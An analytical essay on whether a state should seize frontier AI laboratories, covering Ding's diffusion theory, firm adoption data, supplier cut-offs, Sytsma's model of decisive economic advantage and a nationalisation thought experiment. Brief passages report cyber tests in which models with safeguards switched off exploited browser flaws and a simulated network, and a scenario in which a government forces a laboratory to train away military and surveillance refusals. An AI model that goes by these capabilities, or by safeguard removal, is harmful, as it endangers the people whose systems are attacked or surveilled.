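3. No country can keep such a technology, or all the best firms in it, to itself for that long.
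4. Countries therefore differ mainly in how fast they spread it, and this depends above all on how many ordinary engineers can adapt it to a particular trade.
5. The country that spreads it fastest becomes more productive than its rivals and can turn its wealth into military strength.

*From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review of Ding's book by the American think tank FAI, argues that the leading-sector theory implies funding basic research and brilliant individuals, while Ding's theory implies funding broad education, especially in engineering.

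### Three industrial revolutions

Ding uses the first industrial revolution, which took place in Britain between about 1780 and 1840, to show that a country can pull ahead without being better at inventing. In the leading-sector account, Britain's success came from its cotton mills and inventors like James Watt, who improved the steam engine. Ding objects that the timing is wrong. Industrial output and total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital) rose steeply only decades after the first spinning machines, and during those decades iron machinery was spreading from one trade to the next. France also produced many of the big inventions, but Britain had more people with a working knowledge of mechanics.

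But in a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said he was trying to explain only how technology brought about Britain's rise if technology was the main cause.

Germany led the world in chemicals between 1870 and 1914, but it was the United States that overtook Britain in productivity. The best American chemistry students still went to Germany for their doctorates. According to Ding, the American advantage lay in machine tools and interchangeable parts, which manufacturers of sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods adopted. Universities across the country, not just the elite ones, trained the mechanical engineers who made this possible.

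Electricity shows why the process is slow. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview by the American think tank EIG, Ding describes how factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. Productivity rose after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. The economic historians he relies on find that such changes often took four or five decades.

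Japan is a test case for a country that has the leading sectors and little else. In the 1980s its companies dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, and Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls Washington's intense fear that Japan would become the foremost economic power. Japanese productivity had risen from about 30 per cent of the American level to within 5 or 10 per cent of it, depending on the measure, but it stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that American firms used computers far more widely than Japanese firms did, above all in services, because American universities trained many more software engineers. Japan's education ministry controlled the curriculum centrally and concentrated on a few centres of excellence. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to Japan's troubles.

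He also cites the Soviet Union in an interview with Schneider, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. It had more PhDs in science and engineering than the United States and did very well in state-organised missions such as the Sputnik satellite. But in 1969 the CIA judged that it lacked the means to spread new techniques quickly through its economy. Opponents of seizure may find this his most useful case, because it distinguishes what a state can achieve through a secret project from what it can achieve across its economy. The comparison has limits, because Moscow planned the whole economy, whereas a government that took over a few AI laboratories would leave most firms alone.

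Because three or four cases can't settle much, Ding also ran a statistical test on 19 advanced and emerging economies between 1995 and 2020. He found that countries with a broader base of software engineering training used computers more widely. This supports the fourth step of his argument, the link from skills to diffusion, but doesn't test whether faster diffusion makes a country a great power. Part of the correlation could also exist because a growing computer industry led universities to train more people.

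For AI, Ding concludes that a country should train many average AI engineers, people who can fit an existing model to an insurer or a steelworks. The few people who can build a new model matter less in his theory.

### The critics and Ding's replies

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raised most of the serious objections, and Ding answered them in the same journal. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only when it is too late for Ding's advice to be useful. If green energy turned out to spread more widely than AI, a country would need different engineers.

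Ding admits that it is hard to predict which technologies will transform the economy. About 20 years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to do so. But he thinks there are early signs, such as how many different kinds of patent build on a technology. Patents that cite work on machine learning come from a much wider range of fields than patents that cite biotechnology. He also suggests asking which of two technologies changes the other. For example, AI is changing how companies make electric cars, while electric cars do little for AI. Drezner's complaint is weaker for AI than for most new technologies because firms in so many industries already use AI.

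David Kang, another of the reviewers, offers a simpler explanation for Japan's failure. He counts Japan's population in the 1990s as about a third of America's (Ding says about half), so Japan would have needed two or three times America's output per person to match the size of its economy. China, with four times as many people as America, needs only a quarter of America's output per person. Ding replies that a great power must be both large and efficient, because a big population also uses up resources on welfare and domestic security. He says Japan's challenge was real, since its output per person reached about 85 per cent of America's and its total output 71 per cent.

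These two percentages can't be based on the same prices. Half as many people, each producing 85 per cent as much, would produce about 43 per cent of America's output. The higher figure probably uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong. So Kang has a point about Japan, and Japan is weaker evidence for Ding's argument than it looks. Kang's argument also means that China could overtake the United States in total output even if it used AI less well per worker.

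Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to tell which institutions spread a technology well without already knowing which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he has not answered this. The institutions have changed form each time, from night lectures at British mechanics' institutes to degrees in computer science, and he claims only that their function stayed the same. Without a clear answer, it is easy to argue in a circle that a country must have had good training because the technology spread there.

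Drezner also doubts that governments can act on a theory whose benefits take decades to arrive. This is an obstacle in the debate over seizure, because a president would be blamed for stolen weights at once, while the gains from wider use might come two presidents later. Ding answers that leaders can at least avoid doing harm, for instance by not turning away the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

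### Whether AI will spread faster

The most consequential objection is that AI may not need decades to spread. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Ding, points out that America already has a national market, plenty of venture capital and business leaders who expect large gains from new technology. Factories had to wait for power stations and wiring before they could use electricity, but most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI requires. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and could become the main driver of its own spread.

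In the December 2024 EIG interview, Ding raised the possibility that AI systems could help build better AI systems, so that progress feeds on itself. He called this a reasonable view but still expected AI to take a long time to spread commercially, because people would have to monitor the systems and firms would have to reorganise.

He gave that answer before coding agents, programs that carry out whole programming tasks by themselves, came into wide use. The disagreement is about whether AI can do the reorganising. If an insurer could ask an agent to clean up its claims records, rewrite and test its procedures, and train the clerks, it would get most of its complementary assets from the supplier of the model, in months rather than years.

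Faster diffusion would bring the benefits of wide use sooner, which helps the case for letting AI spread. But it would also undermine Ding's explanation of who benefits. If the model did the engineer's work, a large stock of ordinary engineers would matter less, and having the best model and enough chips to run it would matter more. The advantage would again depend more on things a state can seize or withhold.

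### What firms were getting from AI in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample totalling about 1.2 million firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. If it kept growing by half a point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in early 2031. That would be quicker than the decades Ding describes, but it is only a rough guide because new technologies rarely spread at a steady rate.

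Victor Seow, a historian of technology who also reviewed the book, asks what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure. The Census figure counts a plumber who once asked a chatbot to word an invoice the same as a bank that has rebuilt its lending department around AI, even though the bank may employ 10,000 times as many people. A rising percentage therefore doesn't show that firms have made the changes that Ding thinks raise productivity.

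Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. These are managers' own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. Profit is also a poor measure of what a country gains. If every insurer cuts its costs with AI and then competes on price, policyholders benefit and profits may not change.

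The best evidence on the gap between capability and results comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Microsoft's internal records helped show when each developer began using AI tools. The paper compares each one with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many people who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

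They looked at three generations of tools: programs that suggest code as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task alone. Saved code changes, or commits, rose by about 40 per cent with the first generation, 140 per cent with the first two and 180 per cent with all three. But the gains shrank at each later stage:

| Stage of work | Level after adopting all three generations of tools (before = 1) |
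|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Versions released to users | 1.3 |

They then looked at four places where people get software, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. New apps had become more common since the middle of 2025, though by different amounts in each. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or people need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

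The study may overstate the gains if developers adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To limit this, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on 12 weeks of earlier activity and, as a check, ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI. Data from GitHub and the app stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. The study also cites a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19 per cent slower, though other studies of newer agents found gains of 35 to 40 per cent.

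### What complementary assets do in the gap

Somebody has to review the extra code, fit it into the rest of the program, decide whether to release it and persuade people to use it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and this human work is 0.25, which is low. A high elasticity means that more of one input easily makes up for less of the other, and a value near zero means that the two are useful only together.

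A simplified version of their model has just one step. Write A for the amount of code, H for the human work of checking and releasing it, and set both to 1 before AI arrives. If the two count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. The equal weights are an assumption, so the results only illustrate how the parts interact:

| Code (A) | Human work on checking and release (H) | Output |
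|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

A firm that produces 2.8 times as much code but changes nothing else gets 24 per cent more output, and even unlimited code would raise that only to 26 per cent. Doubling its checking capacity without AI gives 21 per cent more output. Combining 2.8 times the code with double the checking capacity gives 127 per cent more. Two firms with the same AI model can therefore get very different results, mostly because of differences in complementary assets such as checking capacity.

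In a hospital, these assets include clean patient records, doctors who know when to distrust the model, and approval from regulators, and getting all of them can take years. A government that seized a laboratory would get more of A, which firms already have in abundance compared with H. If it then kept the best model secret, only the laboratory and the agencies it chose could provide any H.

Better models might remove the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues say much depends on whether future tools write code that needs less checking or take over more of the later stages. The autonomous agents in their study already prepared whole changes for approval, but a person still had to review them. They also warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so their numbers may not apply elsewhere. The gap could well be wider where firms have less experience with AI.

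### Many users and few suppliers

Even if the benefits of AI lie in the habits of a million firms, someone may still be able to withhold them. A million factories may use electricity from one power company, which can disconnect any of them. Wei and Solingen ask in their review whether dependence on foreign platforms and standards could become a similar bottleneck. Ding's theory deals mostly with what happens inside a country, and he does not address the question in his reply.

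The supply of AI is highly concentrated. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, cites an index in which the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power for advanced AI and all 50 top-ranked models. Other countries depend, to varying degrees, on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them.

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can cut off access to AI. A letter from the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's best models, and because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, Fable 5 went offline worldwide. Businesses that reached the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same moment, some in the middle of a task, and usually had no claim under their contracts. A second letter two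 weeks later exempted some trusted partners. Lawyers cited by Woodward and Rogoyski say no government had previously enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. The French president warned that Europe could not build on models that somebody might turn off overnight.

Washington did this without owning any part of Anthropic. A licence requirement can give the state much of the power to deny AI to foreigners while the company keeps selling at home. The June order was clumsy because Anthropic had no way to separate American users from foreign ones. A company that had built one in advance could probably have kept its American customers online.

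A supplier can also cut off a customer for its own reasons. On 28 August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, had bought Cursor. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. That gave Cursor about 11 weeks to move its users to other developers' models, whereas Anthropic's customers had no warning. Developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor would have to change how they worked, even though they had done nothing to OpenAI.

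The harm from a cut-off depends on the next best model a firm can use. In the formula above, if a firm fell back one generation of tools, from 2.8 times as much code to 2.4 times, its output would fall only from 1.24 to 1.23, because people are the bottleneck. A firm left with no AI at all would lose the whole 24 per cent gain. A supplier therefore has much more leverage over a customer with no alternative than over one who can switch to a model a few months older.

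Computer security is an exception, because a small gap between models can decide whether an attack or a defence works. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 included 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. On average, the strongest closed models ran their own code on the target in about 20 of these cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. On the simulated company network with the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had all of that ability. Even so, a bank cut off from the best models could keep its customer service running on Kimi K3 and still be worse at finding flaws in its own systems than an attacker who kept access.

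The threat of a cut-off also works badly on China, the rival that worries Washington most. Anthropic already refuses to sell there, and Chinese firms have their own strong models, so a letter from the Commerce Department would take little from them. It would do far more damage to firms in Europe, Japan or the Gulf. If Washington used the threat often, those countries would look for other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being a US ally. American AI companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to resist further orders.

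Building a national alternative is difficult. About 70 per cent of the "sovereign AI" projects in the index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies still has to buy American chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China as part of the arrangement.

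Open-weight models are a cheaper way to avoid depending on a supplier. A government can run one at home for its sensitive work for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, and adapt it to a national language for a few million more. No supplier can switch off a model the government has already downloaded. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, which is close enough for most office work and a good deal of routine security work.

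Relying on open-weight models is less secure than it looks, because the machines that run them still need imported chips and China, the source of most of the best ones, could withhold future models. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models prompted a protest letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies, followed two days later by a statement from Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others. The leading developers of closed models did not initially sign the statement. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and the machines to run them, rather than count on downloading the weights later. A copy would still work after a ban but would not improve, so it may be worth little after a year or two for work where the newest models are much better.

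## Whether use by firms makes the lead last

A country whose firms use AI widely can gain a great deal and still lose its lead, because firms elsewhere can adopt the same technology. Its lead will last only if wide use improves its AI, or pays for more chips, faster than rivals can catch up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) uses a mathematical model to show when that would happen. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead in income that keeps widening until the follower can no longer close it, and he leaves open whether it would bring military or political power.

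### Three gaps between two economies

The model has two competing blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- **Technology (x):** how much better the leader's AI is at raising productivity.
- **Deployment (z):** how much further the leader has put AI to work across its economy.
- **Hardware (h):** how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and power.

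Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the two blocs are level, 0.5 means that the leader has about 1.65 times as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times. The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that has faded and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows, with y for the income gap:

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = λz·z + ρ·x

change in h = λh·h + μ·y

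The parameter λx determines whether a technology gap shrinks or grows by itself. If the follower can imitate the leader quickly, λx is negative and the gap shrinks. At −0.14, it halves in about five years. If AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, λx is positive and the gap grows. The model always makes λz and λh negative, because the follower's firms adopt AI and build data centres too.

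The other three parameters link the gaps. β measures how much the leader's AI improves through wider use, which produces data and experience. ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages further use, and μ measures how much extra hardware the leader builds with its extra income.

Hardware is scarce when the leader wants to use more AI than its chips can run. It then learns only from the AI it can run, so h replaces z in the first equation.

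### Two conditions for a lasting lead

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and λx is negative. A technology gap of 1 then has these effects:

1. Better AI adds ρ a year to the deployment gap.
2. The follower's firms catch up, which removes a share |λz| of the deployment gap each year, so that gap levels off at ρ ÷ |λz|.
3. The leader learns from its extra use, which adds β × ρ ÷ |λz| a year to the technology gap.
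4. Imitation removes |λx| a year from the technology gap.

The lead widens if learning adds more than imitation removes. Since λx and λz are both negative, their product is positive, and the condition becomes

βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Neither link has to be strong enough alone, because only their product matters.

When hardware is scarce, demand for AI can't raise its use, so the loop has to run through money. A technology gap of 1 raises the leader's income, and the leader spends some of the extra on hardware, which adds μ a year to the hardware gap. The new hardware raises income further and pays for more hardware, while the follower's own building wears the gap down. The hardware gap levels off at μ ÷ (|λh| − μ). The leader learns β times that amount a year, and the lead widens if this exceeds what imitation removes:

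βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Scarce chips therefore slow the leader but can also protect its lead, because a poorer follower has less money to buy them. This second formula assumes that investment responds quickly to profit. Slower investment mainly delays the outcome.

If λx is positive, the right-hand side of the first condition is negative and the left-hand side can't be, so the condition always holds. The same is true of the second condition for the values Sytsma simulated. The lead then widens even if firms learn nothing from using AI.

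### Checking the conditions on examples

Sytsma invented several sets of values to illustrate different futures. In the three below, λx, λz and λh are equal.

| Example | λx, λz and λh | β | ρ | μ | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625, closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, closes |
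| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225, widens | 0.01 < 0.015, closes slowly |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04, widens | 0.09 > 0.02, widens |

In the "scaling wall" example, AI stops improving quickly and the follower catches up. The "development flywheel" example meets both conditions even though imitation is fast. The equations imply that its logarithmic gaps eventually double about once a year with plentiful hardware, but only every four and a half years with scarce hardware.

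The "stable gap" depends on the supply of chips. If chips are scarce, the lead would shrink slowly, taking about 32 years to halve. If they are plentiful, the same lead would double about every five years. A fourth example, "intelligence explosion", sets λx at 0.1, so the gap widens while use by firms contributes little.

The flywheel example relies on a very large β. If the leader used AI 1.65 times as intensively as the follower, a β of 0.9 would make the leader's technology about 57 per cent better, relative to the follower's, after a year of learning at that rate. Sytsma says the strength of the link from use to better technology, and of the link from better technology to wider use, is "entirely without empirical precedent".

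The record of the leading companies gives weak evidence about β. ChatGPT has been the most widely used chatbot since it appeared in 2022, yet Google and Anthropic have each overtaken OpenAI's best model at times. If use improved models as strongly as in the flywheel example, OpenAI should have pulled away from them. The evidence is weak because the companies also differ in chips, staff and methods, and competitors can use distillation to recover some of what a developer learns from its users. A better test would compare how much a model improves on tasks customers often give it with how much it improves on equally hard tasks they rarely give it.

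### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over a simulated 20 years. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, let investment respond quickly or slowly, and drew the uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges. Depending on the combination of head start and investment speed, 20 to 24 per cent of runs converged, and in 39 to 62 per cent the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower. If the two started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to open a gap that large. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich.

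A longer head start made extreme leads more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. With quick investment, 46 per cent of runs reached the hundredfold gap with a three-month head start and 62 per cent with a two-year one, while about a fifth converged in both cases. Extra months gained through secrecy would therefore put a country further ahead at the start, but in this model they can't turn a closing gap into a widening one. Secrecy could do that only by changing the parameters, for instance by slowing imitation.

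Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel. Flywheel cases are rare because the leader soon wants more AI than its chips can run, even though the flywheel condition, βρ > λxλz, holds for about 86 per cent of the possible combinations with a negative λx in Sytsma's ranges.

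### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values, which make a lead feed itself, cover 0.50 of that 0.80 range, so about 62 per cent of runs had to diverge and at most 38 per cent could converge. If he had drawn λx from −0.30 to 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

The results are more useful when split by the sign of λx. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive value, and 1,942 of them, or 78 per cent, reached the hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative value, 82 did, or about 5 per cent. Readers can therefore put in their own probability p that λx is positive:

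chance of a hundredfold gap ≈ 0.78 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

Someone who gives a self-feeding lead a 10 per cent chance would get about 12 per cent, and someone who gives it a 90 per cent chance would get about 71 per cent. Both results still depend on Sytsma's ranges for the other parameters.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a chain of guesses. AI software has been doubling the effect of computing power about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards technology in his sense, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation:

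0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

If only a tenth survived, the result would be 0.21. The calculation also gives an extra speed, while the model multiplies λx by the size of the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

The lower limit is also open to question. Sytsma based it on studies suggesting that the value of research fades by about 15 per cent a year, and he doubled that rate to allow for faster imitation. At −0.30, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of how rival countries might agree to pause AI, Gan (2026) assumes that a follower closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining capability gap each month through imitation, which is more than four times as fast. The two models measure technology differently and Gan did not measure the rate directly, but followers may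 well imitate faster than any of Sytsma's runs allow.

### If AI doesn't fully replace workers

In the model, AI can do every job a person can. Effective labour is the number of people plus η times the number of AI workers, where η is the number of people whose work one AI worker does. Sytsma drew values of η between 1 and 16. He set the upper limit by assuming that an AI works 168 hours a week instead of 40 and is up to four times as efficient as a person.

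So a firm can always produce more by adding AI, and never has to wait for a person to check the work. Demirer and colleagues' low elasticity for software, 0.25, points the other way. Sytsma's appendix has a formula for how strongly effective labour responds to more AI when the two are imperfect substitutes:

response = q^ε ÷ (1 + q^ε), where ε = 1 − 1/σ

Here q is the ratio of AI labour to human labour, adjusted for productivity, and σ is the elasticity. If q is 2.8 and AI can fully replace people, the response is 0.74, so 10 per cent more AI gives about 7 per cent more effective labour. If the elasticity is 0.25, the response is 0.04, and the same increase gives about 0.4 per cent more. Assuming full replacement makes wide use look far more productive than it would be if the bottleneck in software were typical.

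If human work remains a bottleneck, wide use of AI brings in less extra income, and the leader has less to spend on hardware. This weakens the loop behind the second condition. Sytsma points out that a decisive advantage could still arise, though more slowly, and that a positive λx could still drive it if the bottleneck didn't also hold back AI research. The model describes an economy in which AI has already replaced workers, so its parameters can't be estimated from the share of firms using AI today.

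Sytsma lists other simplifications. The blocs don't trade goods, no third country takes part, and nobody loses control of an AI system. The parameters also stay fixed, although a follower would probably try harder to catch up as the gap grew. He notes that the gap would then be very large but finite, rather than growing forever.

### What a measured lag says about λx

Open-weight models have stayed three to four months behind the leader on Epoch AI's general index. This steady lag means only that they are improving as fast as the leader, which they could do by copying or through their own research, so it doesn't show that λx is negative.

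Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the two. In his model a follower's speed is the sum of its own research and its imitation of the leader. If the leader stops, imitation slows down as the follower runs out of things to copy. Write u for the ratio of imitation to own research when the leader stops. In the simple version, in which the follower's own research keeps a constant speed,

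months to catch up ÷ lag in months = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

A follower that relies entirely on its own research catches up in the length of the lag, so it closes a six-month lag in six months. If imitation supplies about four-fifths of its progress, catching up takes twelve months. Gan took the twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the four-fifths figure depends on the group's judgment. For a four-month lag and the same twelve-month catch-up, the formula gives an imitation share of 94 per cent.

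A state considering secrecy needs to know how much of a follower's progress comes from imitation and how much from its own research. Cutting off access would sharply slow a follower that relies on imitation but do little to one that relies on its own research, even if both lag the leader by the same amount on every test.

The change in the gap over time is a little more informative. The average gap Epoch AI measured rose only from about 7 points to 8 between its two studies, whose periods are centred almost two years apart. If the gap had compounded at Sytsma's maximum rate of 0.50 over that time, it would have reached about 17 points. A λx that high therefore doesn't fit the recent past unless something else was shrinking the gap. But a steady gap fits both a λx near zero and strong imitation balanced by a steady advantage for the leader, such as more chips.

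*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries must give up AI regulation to stay ahead, cites a larger change. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Taken literally, this would mean a λx of about −1.6, far below Sytsma's range. But some of the narrowing may come from the tests, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and the gap has to shrink as both models approach that maximum, even if one is still improving faster. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

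A lag measured today may also be a poor guide to λx in a few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes signs from the past year that AI is speeding up AI research. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that AI systems alone can speed up, without any growth in human labour or training compute, and warns against equating this with the full automation of research. Even self-sustaining acceleration would not guarantee a positive λx, because a follower might copy the improvements fast enough to keep up.

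Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that if growth keeps accelerating, a country's initial economic lead gets bigger over time. A reply to it on the forum LessWrong adds a reason why imitation might not keep pace. People leak and spy at human speed, so if a country's progress became 100 times faster, ideas would not leave it 100 times faster.

Gan's figures show how λx could change sign. When the leader becomes slightly more capable, its research speeds up, and the follower also has more to copy. At the start of the 18-month period in which Gan's AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists, the boost to the follower is nearly four times as large as the boost to the leader. The leader's research then accelerates while the follower's rate of imitation stays the same, and after about 12 months the boost to the leader is larger. So by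 this calculation, a lead that tended to shrink at the beginning would reinforce itself near the end, and measuring λx early on would give the wrong sign for the last six months.

The lag also covers only the technology gap. In a newsletter summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that the efficiency gains behind DeepSeek's R1 model narrowed the capability gap without necessarily narrowing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. A country's income lead could therefore widen while its lead in capability shrinks. To tell whether this is happening, a government would have to track how fast firms expand their use of AI, how much of the resulting income goes into chips and data centres, and how much developers learn from use.

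### Secrecy and wide use in the model

The model doesn't include a takeover, but secrecy would affect its parameters in two ways. It would slow imitation, moving a negative λx towards zero. If it also kept AI from most firms, it would reduce β and ρ. When hardware is plentiful, these losses multiply, so halving both β and ρ cuts their product to a quarter. Secrecy would then have to cut the imitation rate by three-quarters to keep the same ratio between the two sides of the condition.

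The table below starts from the "stable gap" example and shows how fast the gap would eventually grow or shrink each year. The halvings are invented.

| Policy | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use, normal imitation | +13% | −2.2% |
| Wide use, imitation halved | +17% | +1.3% |
| Restricted use (β and ρ halved), imitation halved | +3% | −1.6% |

The lead does best in the second row, where the state helps developers stop leaks while they keep selling to firms. When hardware is scarce, that combination makes a closing gap widen, and restricting use makes it close again. A developer may find it hard to stop leaks while selling answers, since it can protect its weights but can't fully prevent distillation.

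If λx is already positive, the lead grows under every policy, and protecting weights and methods becomes more valuable because the follower can do little to stop the leader. Sytsma tested this by letting the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. One of the follower's options was "full-stack denial", a package that slows the leader's research and its building of hardware. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases with a negative λx but only 12 per cent of those with a positive one. The measures resemble American export controls, although in the model the country that is behind uses them. The runs with a positive λx also reached the hundredfold gap sooner, typically after about 10 years, against about 14.5 for the others.

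Sytsma assumes that the same country starts ahead in all three gaps, but the country with the best models could be behind in using them. Suppose that the flywheel values hold, hardware is plentiful, and country A's technology is 22 per cent better while country B uses AI 35 per cent more intensively. In logarithms, A is 0.2 ahead in technology and 0.3 behind in use. These values give the two gaps equal weight, so B pulls away because its lead in use is larger. A would lose its technology lead within a year. If feedback from use is this strong, a state that kept the best model for its own agencies could lose the lead it was trying to protect.

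China might be an example of country B. Sytsma thinks it could gain an advantage without having the best models, because it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the US and Chinese economies, found that the United States keeps a stable lead in output while AI mainly assists workers. Once AI systems produce things independently, their number and ability matter more, and China gradually narrows the gap and, under some conditions, overtakes the United States.

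If λx is negative and the other feedbacks are weak, any lead is temporary, and its value depends on what a country does before rivals catch up. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) predicts that most AI discoveries will come from outside government and reach America's rivals quickly. It urges Washington to build institutions that can turn these discoveries into defences and military capabilities before rivals get them. That would require agencies that can test and adopt commercial AI within months.

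## What happens to a laboratory's lead when the state takes it over

A state that seizes a laboratory for its lead needs the laboratory to keep improving its models, because rivals will keep improving theirs. A former engineer at a frontier laboratory, who writes under the name jhallard, doubts that a seized laboratory would. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) is a thought experiment that extends that February's dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic into an imagined takeover. In it, jhallard says the specifics are invented but the mechanisms are real, and expects many of the details to turn out wrong.

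### How a takeover could destroy the lead

jhallard assumes that a determined government can change the law to get what it wants, and asks what that would cost it. The scenario has eight steps:

1. The government demands an existing model on its own terms and gets it. Within three months other companies sell better ones, and within a year hobbyists may be running something as good at home.
2. It demands the newest model, which refuses some military and surveillance requests because of how the company trained it. The government forces the company to train a version without the refusals.
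3. Employees obey, but they stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. The new version takes twice as long as usual.
4. Three or four important researchers resign within a month, probably starting with safety specialists who can afford to leave. Reorganising their teams slows the rest of the company.
5. Investors see that the state may take what they paid for. The company's value falls, and it struggles to pay for the computing power it has already ordered.
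6. The government guarantees those payments in return for board seats, reports and classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, and research slows again.
7. Employees' shares lose value, so the people who came for the money leave too. Customers move to better products and take their revenue and data with them.
8. The state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

By step 5 the government has not seized any chips, but the threat of seizure has already left the company short of money for its next model. The later damage can occur without every earlier step. For example, if enough researchers leave, the laboratory falls behind even if investors stay calm.

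The claim that a seized model ages quickly is the best supported. Since GPT-4, the median record-setting model has led Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, described people in the industry asking in mid-October where the developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had gone, when those models were three and two months old. But an old model can still do everything it could before. jhallard accepts that armies often prefer a reliable system to the newest one, and thinks the newest matters most in fields like cyberwarfare, where small advantages add up quickly. A state that wants an advantage there needs both the seized model and the people who will build the next one.

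### Tacit knowledge as a limit on seizure

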